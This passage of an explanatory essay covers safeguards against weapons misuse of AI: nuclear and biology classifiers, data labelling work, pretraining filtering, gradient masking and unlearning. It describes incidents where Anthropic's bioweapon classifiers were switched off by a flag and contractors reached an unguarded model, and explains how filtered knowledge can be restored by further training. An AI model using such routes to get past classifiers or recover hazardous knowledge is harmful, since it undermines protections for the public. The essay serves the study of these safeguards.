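so f is about 0.73. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were about building weapons, whereas Anthropic says that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare on Claude. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false positives among 80 is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%, which would produce a lot of false alarms among real students and engineers. Anthropic suggested that the system would not flag legitimate discussions, which is more than a test of this size can establish.

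When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it raised false alarms about some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know the company had switched it on. This is encouraging, but they were using deliberately alarming prompts, and a real spy would presumably be more careful.

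This arrangement shifts the exposure away from Anthropic more fully than the Constitutional Classifiers did, because the most dangerous knowledge stays with an institution that already had it and guards it. Anthropic holds a list of what to watch for, which should be much less useful to a weapons builder than a set of answers.

In exchange, Anthropic has to trust the agency. It can't tell whether the list omits something important, and the omissions may follow a pattern, because the facts too secret to hint at are also the ones an attacker would most want. Anthropic's customers have to trust both the company and the agency. The method also requires a government body with deep expertise that is willing to spend a year on the work. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could arrange something similar.

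### The people who read the examples

Before language models could write convincing training data, people had to find and label it. Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, described how people did this for the filter that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT.

From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya. About three dozen people, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, read and labelled the passages. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector for toxic text, which could check ChatGPT's answers and help clean the training data of later models.

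Perrigo reviewed payslips and interviewed four of the workers. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. All four said the reading had scarred them mentally. One described recurring visions after reading a graphic account of sexual abuse. They also said counselling was rare and unhelpful, because the company pressed them to be more productive.

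Sama and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Three workers told Perrigo they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama put the number at 70 and said pay could reach $3.74 an hour. It also said workers could see licensed therapists individually at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that Sama would limit exposure to explicit material and let people opt out.

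Sama ended the contracts eight months early. This spared the workers further exposure, but some lost their jobs and most moved to projects without the monthly bonus for explicit content. The bonus had added about $70 to a basic salary of about $170. One worker recalled telling managers that the work had been a way to provide for their families.

Four interviews can't show how common such harm is. More evidence has since come from content moderators, who do similar work for social media companies. *More than 140 Kenya Facebook moderators diagnosed with severe PTSD* (Guardian, December 2024) describes medical assessments of people who had moderated Facebook posts for the same outsourcing company. The diagnoses were part of a lawsuit, so they don't give a rate for moderators in general. The moderators had also dealt with images and video, which may affect people differently from text. Even so,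 a few unusually sensitive people are unlikely to explain that many diagnoses.

Having a model write the examples could spare people much of this reading. Sharma and colleagues used models for nearly every stage that would otherwise have required someone to read harmful text, including removing refusals and grading. For weapons, however, the main danger is that a reader might use the text, not that it would distress them, so a laboratory that gives people access to unguarded models has to consider who those people are.

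### Eleven months without the biology filters

AI companies pay large numbers of people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use those judgements in training. Anthropic does this through human-feedback platforms staffed by outside vendors. In August 2026, the company disclosed in its *Risk Report* that its classifiers for biological weapons had not been running on these platforms.

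The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers screened none of the conversations on the contractor platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate fixed answers.

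This happened because traffic from the platforms carried a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received an alert about a suspicious conversation or could find one later without going back to the raw transcripts.

This left the vendors' hiring checks as the main barrier, apart from the models' training to refuse. Anthropic acknowledged that many of these checks were weak, and that before April 2026 someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

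The company then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed on the platforms during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
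| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations touched on knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is plausible, but the review is less thorough for red-teaming than for the rest. If none of 30 randomly chosen transcripts is concerning, up to about one in ten of the whole group still could be. Misuse would also be hardest to recognise in red-teaming, because a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous information, and an impostor would ask for the same things. The review relied on a language model to find the suspicious transcripts, so no person saw any it missed.

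Anthropic wrote that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its previous risk report, in February 2026, had not considered the feedback platforms. The company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low.

Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right worry, and is troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak. The prototype's 128-token bug was a small failure of the same kind. In both cases, testers would have learned little about the danger from thousands of hours of attacking the classifier itself.

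A separate incident on the platforms supports his view. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

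### A detector can point towards the hazard

A finished detector can be risky to share even without its training data. Drug developers use software to predict whether a molecule will be toxic so they can discard harmful candidates early. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described what happened when they reversed the purpose of such a system.

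A small American company had a model that proposed new molecules as possible medicines and avoided any it predicted to be toxic. For a conference on the security implications of new technology, researchers, some of whom worked there, changed the model to favor molecules it predicted to be toxic. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules it predicted to be even more toxic.

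The researchers made none of these molecules, and a prediction of toxicity can be wrong. A weapons builder would also need much more than a list of candidates, such as a way to produce them. But the experiment required no new knowledge of poisons. The model could avoid toxic molecules only because it could estimate toxicity, and the same estimates worked equally well for finding them.

The lesson applies less directly to classifiers that read text. They learn to recognise what weapons advice looks like but may be unable to tell a correct recipe from a plausible but useless one, so they would be a poor guide for someone trying to build a weapon. A stolen copy would be more useful for attacking the safeguard, because whoever had it could privately test ways to get disguised text past it for as long as they liked.

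Urbina and colleagues suggested that developers of models like theirs could provide access through an interface they control instead of releasing the software, much as OpenAI did with its language models. Scientists could still check whether a molecule was likely to be toxic, while the developer would choose the users and watch for misuse.

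## Filtering dangerous material out of training data

Developers can also use a classifier before training begins, to remove dangerous material from the text a model will learn from. This is called pretraining data filtering. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a language model gets most of its knowledge from a huge collection of text. If the filter works, someone who steals or jailbreaks the model will find little dangerous knowledge in it.

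Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters (the weights) for anyone to download and change. Users can run such a model without any separate classifier and can usually train away its refusals at little cost, but restoring knowledge that was filtered out of the training data can be harder.

The filter itself can't be ignorant, and when it has finished, its developers have a sorted collection of everything it caught.

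### How Deep Ignorance sorted its documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to know little about topics close to biological weapons. They worked with "proxy" knowledge, which is near enough to the real hazard to stand in for it but harmless enough to study openly. Experts on an earlier project had collected 24,453 research papers on such knowledge, along with a multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio.

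The filter has two stages.

| | Blocklist | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Every document | Only documents the blocklist flagged |
| When it rejects a document | It finds two or more terms from a list of 6,178 | It gives any part of the document more than about a 1% chance of being unwanted |
| What its developers built it from | 15,231 of the papers | The same papers, rewritten versions of them, and harmless text |
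| Share of documents removed | 8.42% in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage, when used alone | 4.96% in the final stage, after the blocklist |

The researchers built the blocklist by having Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from the papers and then check that each was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in papers on the unwanted topics. Searching for these terms takes little compute, and instructions in a hostile document have no effect on a word search.

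The blocklist is also crude and includes terms such as "bioinformatics". On a test set it caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. More than a third of that test set was unwanted material, a far higher share than on the open web, so most of the roughly 35 million documents the blocklist removed from the main training collection were probably harmless.

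The classifier is a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, a third of them on the unwanted topics. The experts had collected only scientific papers, and a classifier trained on those alone might have missed the same facts in another form, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. Llama also labelled about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. Training the filter therefore required both papers chosen by experts and a model that already contained information about the subject.

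The threshold is set low, at 1%, so that the classifier rejects any document with even a small estimated chance of being dangerous. With a threshold of 50%, the two filtering stages together removed only 0.94% of documents from the main training stage and 2.02% from the final one.

### What the filtered models did not learn

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, replacing the removed text so that every model trained for equally long. Even the version of the filter that needed the most computation added less than 1% to the total.

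The two main filtered models used only the blocklist in the main stage of training. One of them added the classifier in the final stage, a shorter period of training on higher-quality text. Another model used both filters throughout.

| Main stage | Final stage | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
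| Blocklist | Both filters | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both filters | Both filters | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The third and fourth columns measure the unwanted knowledge, and random guessing would score 25% on both. When the researchers scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options, the filtered models scored close to chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Filtering hardly reduced the models' general ability.

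The unfiltered model was weak because the researchers had stopped training when it got about half of the full WMDP-Bio test right. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise have become an expert. Anthropic tried a similar method on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering cut a model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third.

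#### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models on the 24,453 papers themselves to test how long the effect of filtering would last. The filtered models resisted learning the material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models that had learned it and then had it suppressed by later training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

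Ten thousand training steps take little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these training runs used about $50 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

They expect the data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP papers and tests cost more than $200,000 to put together, and a collection on genuinely dangerous subjects would probably need rarer expertise. If so, the filter's developers have to guard their examples carefully, because an attacker would use the same papers to teach the model what it missed. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but not the text they had filtered out.

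#### Information in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The models lacked certain facts but could still read and reason. A model with a search tool might find those facts for itself.

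A later round of training, designed to scramble how the models process text on the unwanted topics, made them much worse at using the abstracts. It worked well combined with filtering, but no defence in the study held up when someone both trained the model further and supplied it with text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could also read the results directly, so the model may add little. This argument seems more convincing for a simple fact than for a long technical paper that a novice couldn't follow.

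### When the missing data are public

The case for filtering is weaker when the removed data are easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in October 2026 with protein language models. These models learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers often publish the weights, and some already leave viral data out of training as a precaution.

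The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Their filter needed much less judgement than the one in Deep Ignorance, because a public database already records which organism each protein comes from. The broadest version of the filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, took out 4.8% of the entries.

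Models became better at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. Those trained without viral proteins gained 99% of the usual improvement on non-viral proteins but only about 36% on viral ones, with a margin of error from 13% to 60%. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of the data, weakened predictions for viral proteins in general nearly two thirds as much as the broadest filter did.

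The losses varied a lot between virus families, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, retroviruses alone accounted for about 78% of the measured loss in general prediction. On mutation effects, retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. The researchers trained each model only once, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance.

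Training the filtered models on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip. At the researchers' assumed price, that cost $47–79, compared with about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model. The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

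These computing prices are a poor guide to security for both protein models and language models. They leave out the work of finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. For language models, that work may cost more than the computing, which would explain why two studies with similarly cheap attacks reach different conclusions about how durable filtering is.

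An attacker may be able to recover some harmful knowledge from a model without the data that was filtered out. Scale, which supplies data for AI, worked with several universities and safety groups to study biological models such as Evo 2, whose developers had excluded data on dangerous pathogens from training. The team found that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's inner layers, where common techniques can recover it.

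Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the sensitive data. They are fairly hopeful about restricting the data, because their models rarely performed well on a viral family without data from that family. But an institution would then have to hold the restricted data and decide which scientists may use it, so the exposure would move to that institution.

### Filtering a skill

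Hacking knowledge is harder to isolate than a set of biological facts, because it draws on the same understanding of software that a model needs to program well. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, including from the simulated environments where the model practises tasks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without these measures.

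The filtered model failed 19% of tasks, about twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%. Their predecessor had failed 67%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model Moonshot released therefore kept about five-sixths of the unfiltered model's improvement over the predecessor.

This may not be a full test of pretraining filtering. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers from the models' similar size that the new model uses the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base model could have learned much about hacking before Moonshot removed anything. But a model that can write and debug complicated software would probably have some ability to find flaws even if it had never read about attacks.

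### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that can only keep or discard whole documents wastes a lot of good text. If a long article on farming contains one sentence about a disease, the filter must either discard the article or keep the sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep models from learning it without harming their knowledge of biology.

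Researchers tested two methods of filtering medical tokens out of training data. The first lets the model read the tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. The second also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

To measure the effect, they compared computing budgets. Suppose a filtered model uses an amount of computation C and ends up predicting medical text with an average error of ℓ. If an ordinary model needs only C₀(ℓ) to reach the same error, the filter has slowed learning by a factor of

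C / C₀(ℓ)

In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the placeholder method slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering whole documents. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology and barely affected other subjects.

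Labelling every token by hand would be impossible, so Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Another model described each feature in words and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The researchers trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to filter the whole collection.

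The researchers also trained the classifier's underlying model on text that was half medical papers, hoping this would help it recognise medical language. This meant training the filter on a large amount of the kind of text it was meant to keep out of the other model's training data.

The labels don't need to be exact. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly worse than one trained on labels for individual tokens. A larger token classifier trained on a weaker one's imperfect labels could also become more accurate than the weaker one, whereas document classifiers could not.

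Mistakes in the filtering itself matter more. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the finished classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but the model then also loses some of its general ability.

Filtering was more effective in larger models, both here and in the protein study. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model is tiny by current standards, so the warning deserves some weight.

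### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but tries to control which part of the model stores it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the idea in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, working with Anthropic, developed it into selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025).

During training, software calculates a gradient for each parameter, which says how to adjust that parameter so that the model predicts the current text better. Shilov and colleagues divide the parameters into a small removable group, θ_forget, and a large permanent group, θ_retain. When the model reads text that carries the label "unwanted", the software sets the permanent group's gradients to zero:

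∇θ = {∇θ_forget, 0}

Only the removable parameters can then learn from that text. Other text gets different treatment.

| Label on the text | Parameters the model uses to read it | Parameters that can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | All | Removable only |
| Safe | Permanent only | Permanent only |
| None | All | All |

The training described in the second row prepares the permanent parameters to work without the removable ones. After training, the developers set every removable parameter to zero, which should remove most of the unwanted knowledge.

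The advantage over filtering is that the labels can miss a lot. Once the removable parameters have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change them more than it changes the rest. Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model that had learned both English and Spanish. In one run the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After the removal, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so the share that leaked into the permanent parameters was

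965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With filtering, the share would be 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In a more realistic test, the researchers tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They labelled whole articles by topic, so articles about medicine or chemistry still contained plenty of biology. For any given level of general ability, their method left less biology in the model than filtering did, even when the filter also removed all the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

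Restoring the removed knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as after strict filtering. It took only 13 million when a standard method had removed the knowledge after training. The researchers expect the model to be able to use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, as the filtered models in Deep Ignorance could.

Nobody knows yet whether this works for real hazards in large models. Shilov and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept, and their models were too small for tests of dangerous ability. The method also has to start early, because the masking rule controls where new knowledge goes but does nothing about what the model already knows. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the rule to a model that had already finished pretraining, and the model still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous biology after the special parameters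 were removed.

This method requires less accurate knowledge of the hazard to label the text than filtering does, but until the developer deletes the removable parameters, it has a more dangerous model on its computers, one that retains the hazardous information. Shilov and colleagues regard this as useful, because one training run yields a safe version for the public and a full version for trusted users such as biosecurity researchers.

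### Whether ignorance weakens judgement

A model that has never read about a danger might fail to recognise it. The first evidence for this came from work on toxic language, such as insults and hate speech. Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that filtering toxic text out of the training data made models less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that including some toxic text in pretraining could make it easier to steer a model away from toxicity afterwards. In their experiments and in similar work by Maini and colleagues, models trained on filtered data and then given safety training were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data.

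These findings seem to conflict with Deep Ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters remove different kinds of material. A model needs no special knowledge to be abusive and can pick up the tendency from ordinary words, so even a model that has never read an insult may produce one and be less able to tell that it has. A laboratory technique depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents can prevent a model from learning it. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis.

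Rathi and Radford tested the worry more directly in 2026. They trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones, then asked them new questions of both kinds. Models trained with the placeholder method refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. A model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The effect of filtering on refusals may therefore depend on how developers filter as well as what they remove.

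Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered models learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is easier than judging whether a sentence is toxic, since toxic sentences mostly contain familiar words. A simple probe on the filtered models' activations distinguished medical text from other text nearly as well as a probe on the unfiltered model. But the probes did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed.

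A filter like the Deep Ignorance blocklist removes a broad area around the hazard, much of it harmless. A model trained on what is left might recognise that a question falls in that area but be unable to tell a student's question from a weapons builder's. Refusing every question in that area would be safe but would annoy users, particularly biologists. Rathi and Radford did not test this case, because they wanted the model to refuse every medical question.

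### An ignorant model with a knowledgeable guard

If the public model can't make fine distinctions about a danger, another component has to. The natural arrangement is to give the public a filtered model and use a separate classifier, which has learned about the hazard, to check conversations. Filtering can't stop a user from pasting dangerous information into a prompt or a search tool from bringing it in, but the classifier can catch it. If someone gets past the classifier, the model's lack of knowledge limits the damage. O'Brien, Rathi and their colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

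Filtering and classifiers may also work better together. Rathi and Radford argue that a model with gaps in its knowledge would have to reason at length to work out a dangerous answer, which would give a classifier more text to judge. This depends on the model writing down its reasoning, but recent models increasingly solve hard problems without doing so.

A probe on the filtered model's activations would probably be a poor guard for the same reason that the model is a poor judge. It might detect the general subject but miss the distinction that matters. The guard therefore needs a separate model trained on the relevant material, which loses much of the computational saving that makes probes attractive.

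Trusted users need a way to get the missing knowledge. Besides the two-version approach, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the filtered model access to a restricted database when an approved scientist is using it. This uses the model's ability to learn from its prompt, which is otherwise a weakness. Rathi and Radford propose making a full version by training a filtered model further on the removed material, which would cost the developer much less than training one from scratch.

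Combining filtering with a guard classifier works only while the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the classifier, and a determined person can then retrain the filtered model if they can get the missing data. A company that keeps its weights private can use both safeguards, but it needs filtering less because its classifiers already stop most attempts at misuse. It has to weigh the extra protection from filtering against the loss of knowledge about subjects that honest customers also ask about.

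Filtering reduces the harm the public model can do and relocates the dangerous knowledge to the filter, the guard and the store of removed documents. Far fewer people can access these than can access a public model. But the store has to be kept for as long as anyone may want to retrain the filter, build a new guard or make a version for trusted users.

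## Why removing knowledge from a model requires a record of it

Filtering has to happen before training. A developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model can train a new one from scratch, which is expensive, or try to change the existing one. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows chosen knowledge. The developer has to specify that knowledge, usually with a forget set, the data whose influence should disappear. Most methods also use a retain set, the data whose influence should stay.

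### What counts as forgotten

Much of the early work on unlearning was about privacy. When someone asks a company to delete their records, the company can erase the files, but a model trained on them may still reproduce parts of them. The natural goal is the model the company would have if it had trained without those records. If A is the training procedure, S the training data and U the records to be deleted, called the forget set, this is the retrained model A(S∖U), where S∖U is everything in S except U.

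*Exact* unlearning produces the same model as training without the deleted item or, if training involves chance, a model drawn from the same probability distribution. A company can do this by retraining from scratch without the item. It can also divide its data among many smaller models at the start, then retrain only those that used the item. Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* that storing so many models takes a lot of space.

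*Certified approximate* unlearning adjusts the existing model and comes with a proof that the result is hard to tell apart from the retrained one. In the definition that Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, use, every set T of possible models must satisfy

Pr(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in T) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match, and the match is exact when both are zero.

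*Heuristic* unlearning has no such proof, so developers have to rely on tests. Most unlearning methods for large language models are heuristic, since formal guarantees for them "remain elusive", according to *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026).

A developer removing dangerous knowledge has a different goal, which is to make the model ignorant of it. Shkabrii and colleagues use both goals. They compare the unlearned model with a retrained one on some benchmarks, but on hazardous knowledge they want it to do no better than random guessing. A retrained model might fail that test because it could work out a dangerous fact from harmless material still in its training data. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists this as one of the main limits on unlearning as a safety measure.

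### Pushing dangerous text off course

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a heuristic method called CUT and the hazardous-knowledge test that O'Brien and colleagues later used to study filtering. CUT keeps a frozen copy of the original model, trains a second copy, and compares their activations at one layer on the same text.

The method first needs a direction in which to push the activations. The frozen model reads a sentence telling it that it is a novice at some topic, such as bioterrorism, and another telling it that it is an expert. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives a list of numbers, h, which should represent a lack of knowledge about the topic. For a dangerous text x_f, training then minimises

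‖M_new(x_f) − (M_old(x_f) + c × h)‖²

where M_new and M_old are the activations of the two copies and c sets how far to push. For a harmless text x_r, it minimises

‖M_new(x_r) − M_old(x_r)‖²

which holds the activations in place. The total is the first term plus α times the second, so a larger α protects general ability more strongly.

A later version, RMU, pushes all dangerous text towards one randomly chosen point instead. Shkabrii and colleagues explain the effect with a model that must forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If the text about both parents is pushed to the same point, the later layers can't tell them apart and must give the same answer for both.

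Li and colleagues tested CUT on two open models. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| General knowledge | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
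| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Both models lost most of their measured hazardous knowledge and kept most of their general knowledge, but they also lost nearly all their introductory virology. The retain set was Wikipedia articles, which gave the unlearning method, CUT, little information about which parts of virology to protect. The researchers had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but CUT worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because similar texts tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

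Further training on cybersecurity text restored the lost cybersecurity knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore present CUT as a safeguard for models that a company runs itself, not for open-weight models.

#### Collecting the dangerous text

CUT's novice and expert sentences need only the names of topics, but the forget set has to contain detailed text. For biology, Li and colleagues used the research papers behind their test questions. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub and had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail about attacks. They kept only passages scoring at least 9, which are the ones an attacker would find most useful.

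All of this was proxy material, so a developer who wanted to remove more dangerous knowledge directly might need a more dangerous collection.

The developer also has to keep the collection, or be able to rebuild it, because each new model needs its own round of unlearning. Li and colleagues searched for the best settings for each model and settled on an α of 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B. Settings that differ this much are unlikely to carry over to the next model, so the developer would need the dangerous text again to find new ones.

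Newer methods have the same requirement. Shkabrii and colleagues propose one called PINT, which trains a model so that its activations contain as little information as possible about the next token of a text it is meant to forget. PINT has to compare those activations with the actual next token, so it needs the text.

### Having a model write the forget set

A language model can write the forget set, so experts don't have to collect the text by hand. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini only the name of a subject. The model divided the subject into ten areas and wrote 20 points on each area for each of four levels of reader, from primary school to PhD. It then wrote five textbook chapters on each of the 800 points, and the researchers used the 20,000 longest sentences as the forget set.

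When the researchers used RMU on Meta's Llama 3 8B, its score on hazardous biology fell from 71.0% to 27.8% with the experts' papers as the forget set, but only to 49.2% with the generated textbook. For cybersecurity, the two kinds of forget set led to similar scores of 24.0% and 26.6%.

A textbook by another model may also leave out some of what the target model has learned. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore have the target model generate its own forget set. Part of their method uses jailbreak techniques to draw out material that ordinary questions miss.

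Both approaches save experts a lot of work, and a developer could delete the generated text after each use. But they move the exposure to a model that still has the knowledge, much as Constitutional Classifiers do with their helpful-only model.

### Different data, same model

Privacy deletion is also difficult because the right result depends on the data that remain. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study "forget-only" unlearning, in which the unlearner receives only the trained model and the items to forget. It has no access to the retained data or any record of the training, except what the model itself contains.

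One example is a very simple learner that receives numbers labelled positive or negative, with every positive above every negative, and stores only the smallest positive as its boundary. Suppose it trains on one of two datasets, and the owner of the number 3 then asks for that number to be deleted.

| Positives in the training data | What the model stores | Right answer after deleting 3 |
|---|---|---|
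| 3, 5, 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 3, 8, 9 | 3 | 8 |

In both cases the unlearner receives a model that stores 3 and a request to delete 3, so it cannot distinguish the two datasets. If it always outputs 5, it is wrong for the second dataset, and a compromise such as 6.5 is wrong for both. Choosing between 5 and 8 at random would often be wrong whichever dataset was used.

Radić and colleagues turn this into a limit on how small ε can be. They also require the unlearner to leave a model mostly unchanged when the request is empty. Otherwise, the unlearner could ignore its input and produce the same useless model every time, which would count as a perfect match.

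Suppose K datasets lead to the same trained model, but their retrained models are far apart once the same items are gone. Let u be the largest chance that an empty request moves a model far enough to risk confusing it with one of the others. In the strictest version of their theorem, which corresponds to the earlier definition with δ = 0,

e^ε ≥ max{ K × (1 − u), (K − 1) / (K × u) }

With two datasets and u = 1%, e^ε must be at least 50, whereas an ε of 1 would allow a factor of only about 2.7. The unlearner has to divide its probability between 5 and 8, so at least one of them, say 5, gets no more than half. The unlearner then misses 5 at least 50% of the time, while a model retrained on the first dataset misses it at most 1% of the time, even after an empty request. An observer could therefore tell the two apart fairly easily.

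The result depends on how the model learns. A learner that stored its whole dataset inside the model could satisfy any deletion request. The hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible gap, is at the other extreme. For this classifier, deleting even one example can leave the retrained models arbitrarily far apart, so no forget-only method that adds a fixed amount of noise can guarantee any finite ε for all datasets.

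### How much the model would have to remember

The second main result is about memory. Let N be the number of possible positions on the number line, n the number of examples in the dataset and m the largest number of examples that one request can delete, with n at least 2m. For the random datasets in the proof, the ordinary learner's boundary carries

log₂(N/n)

bits of information about the data. A model that supports every forget-only request of up to m examples needs on the order of

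m × log₂(N/n)

bits. With 1,024,000 positions, 1,000 examples and requests of up to 100, that is roughly 1,000 bits instead of 10.

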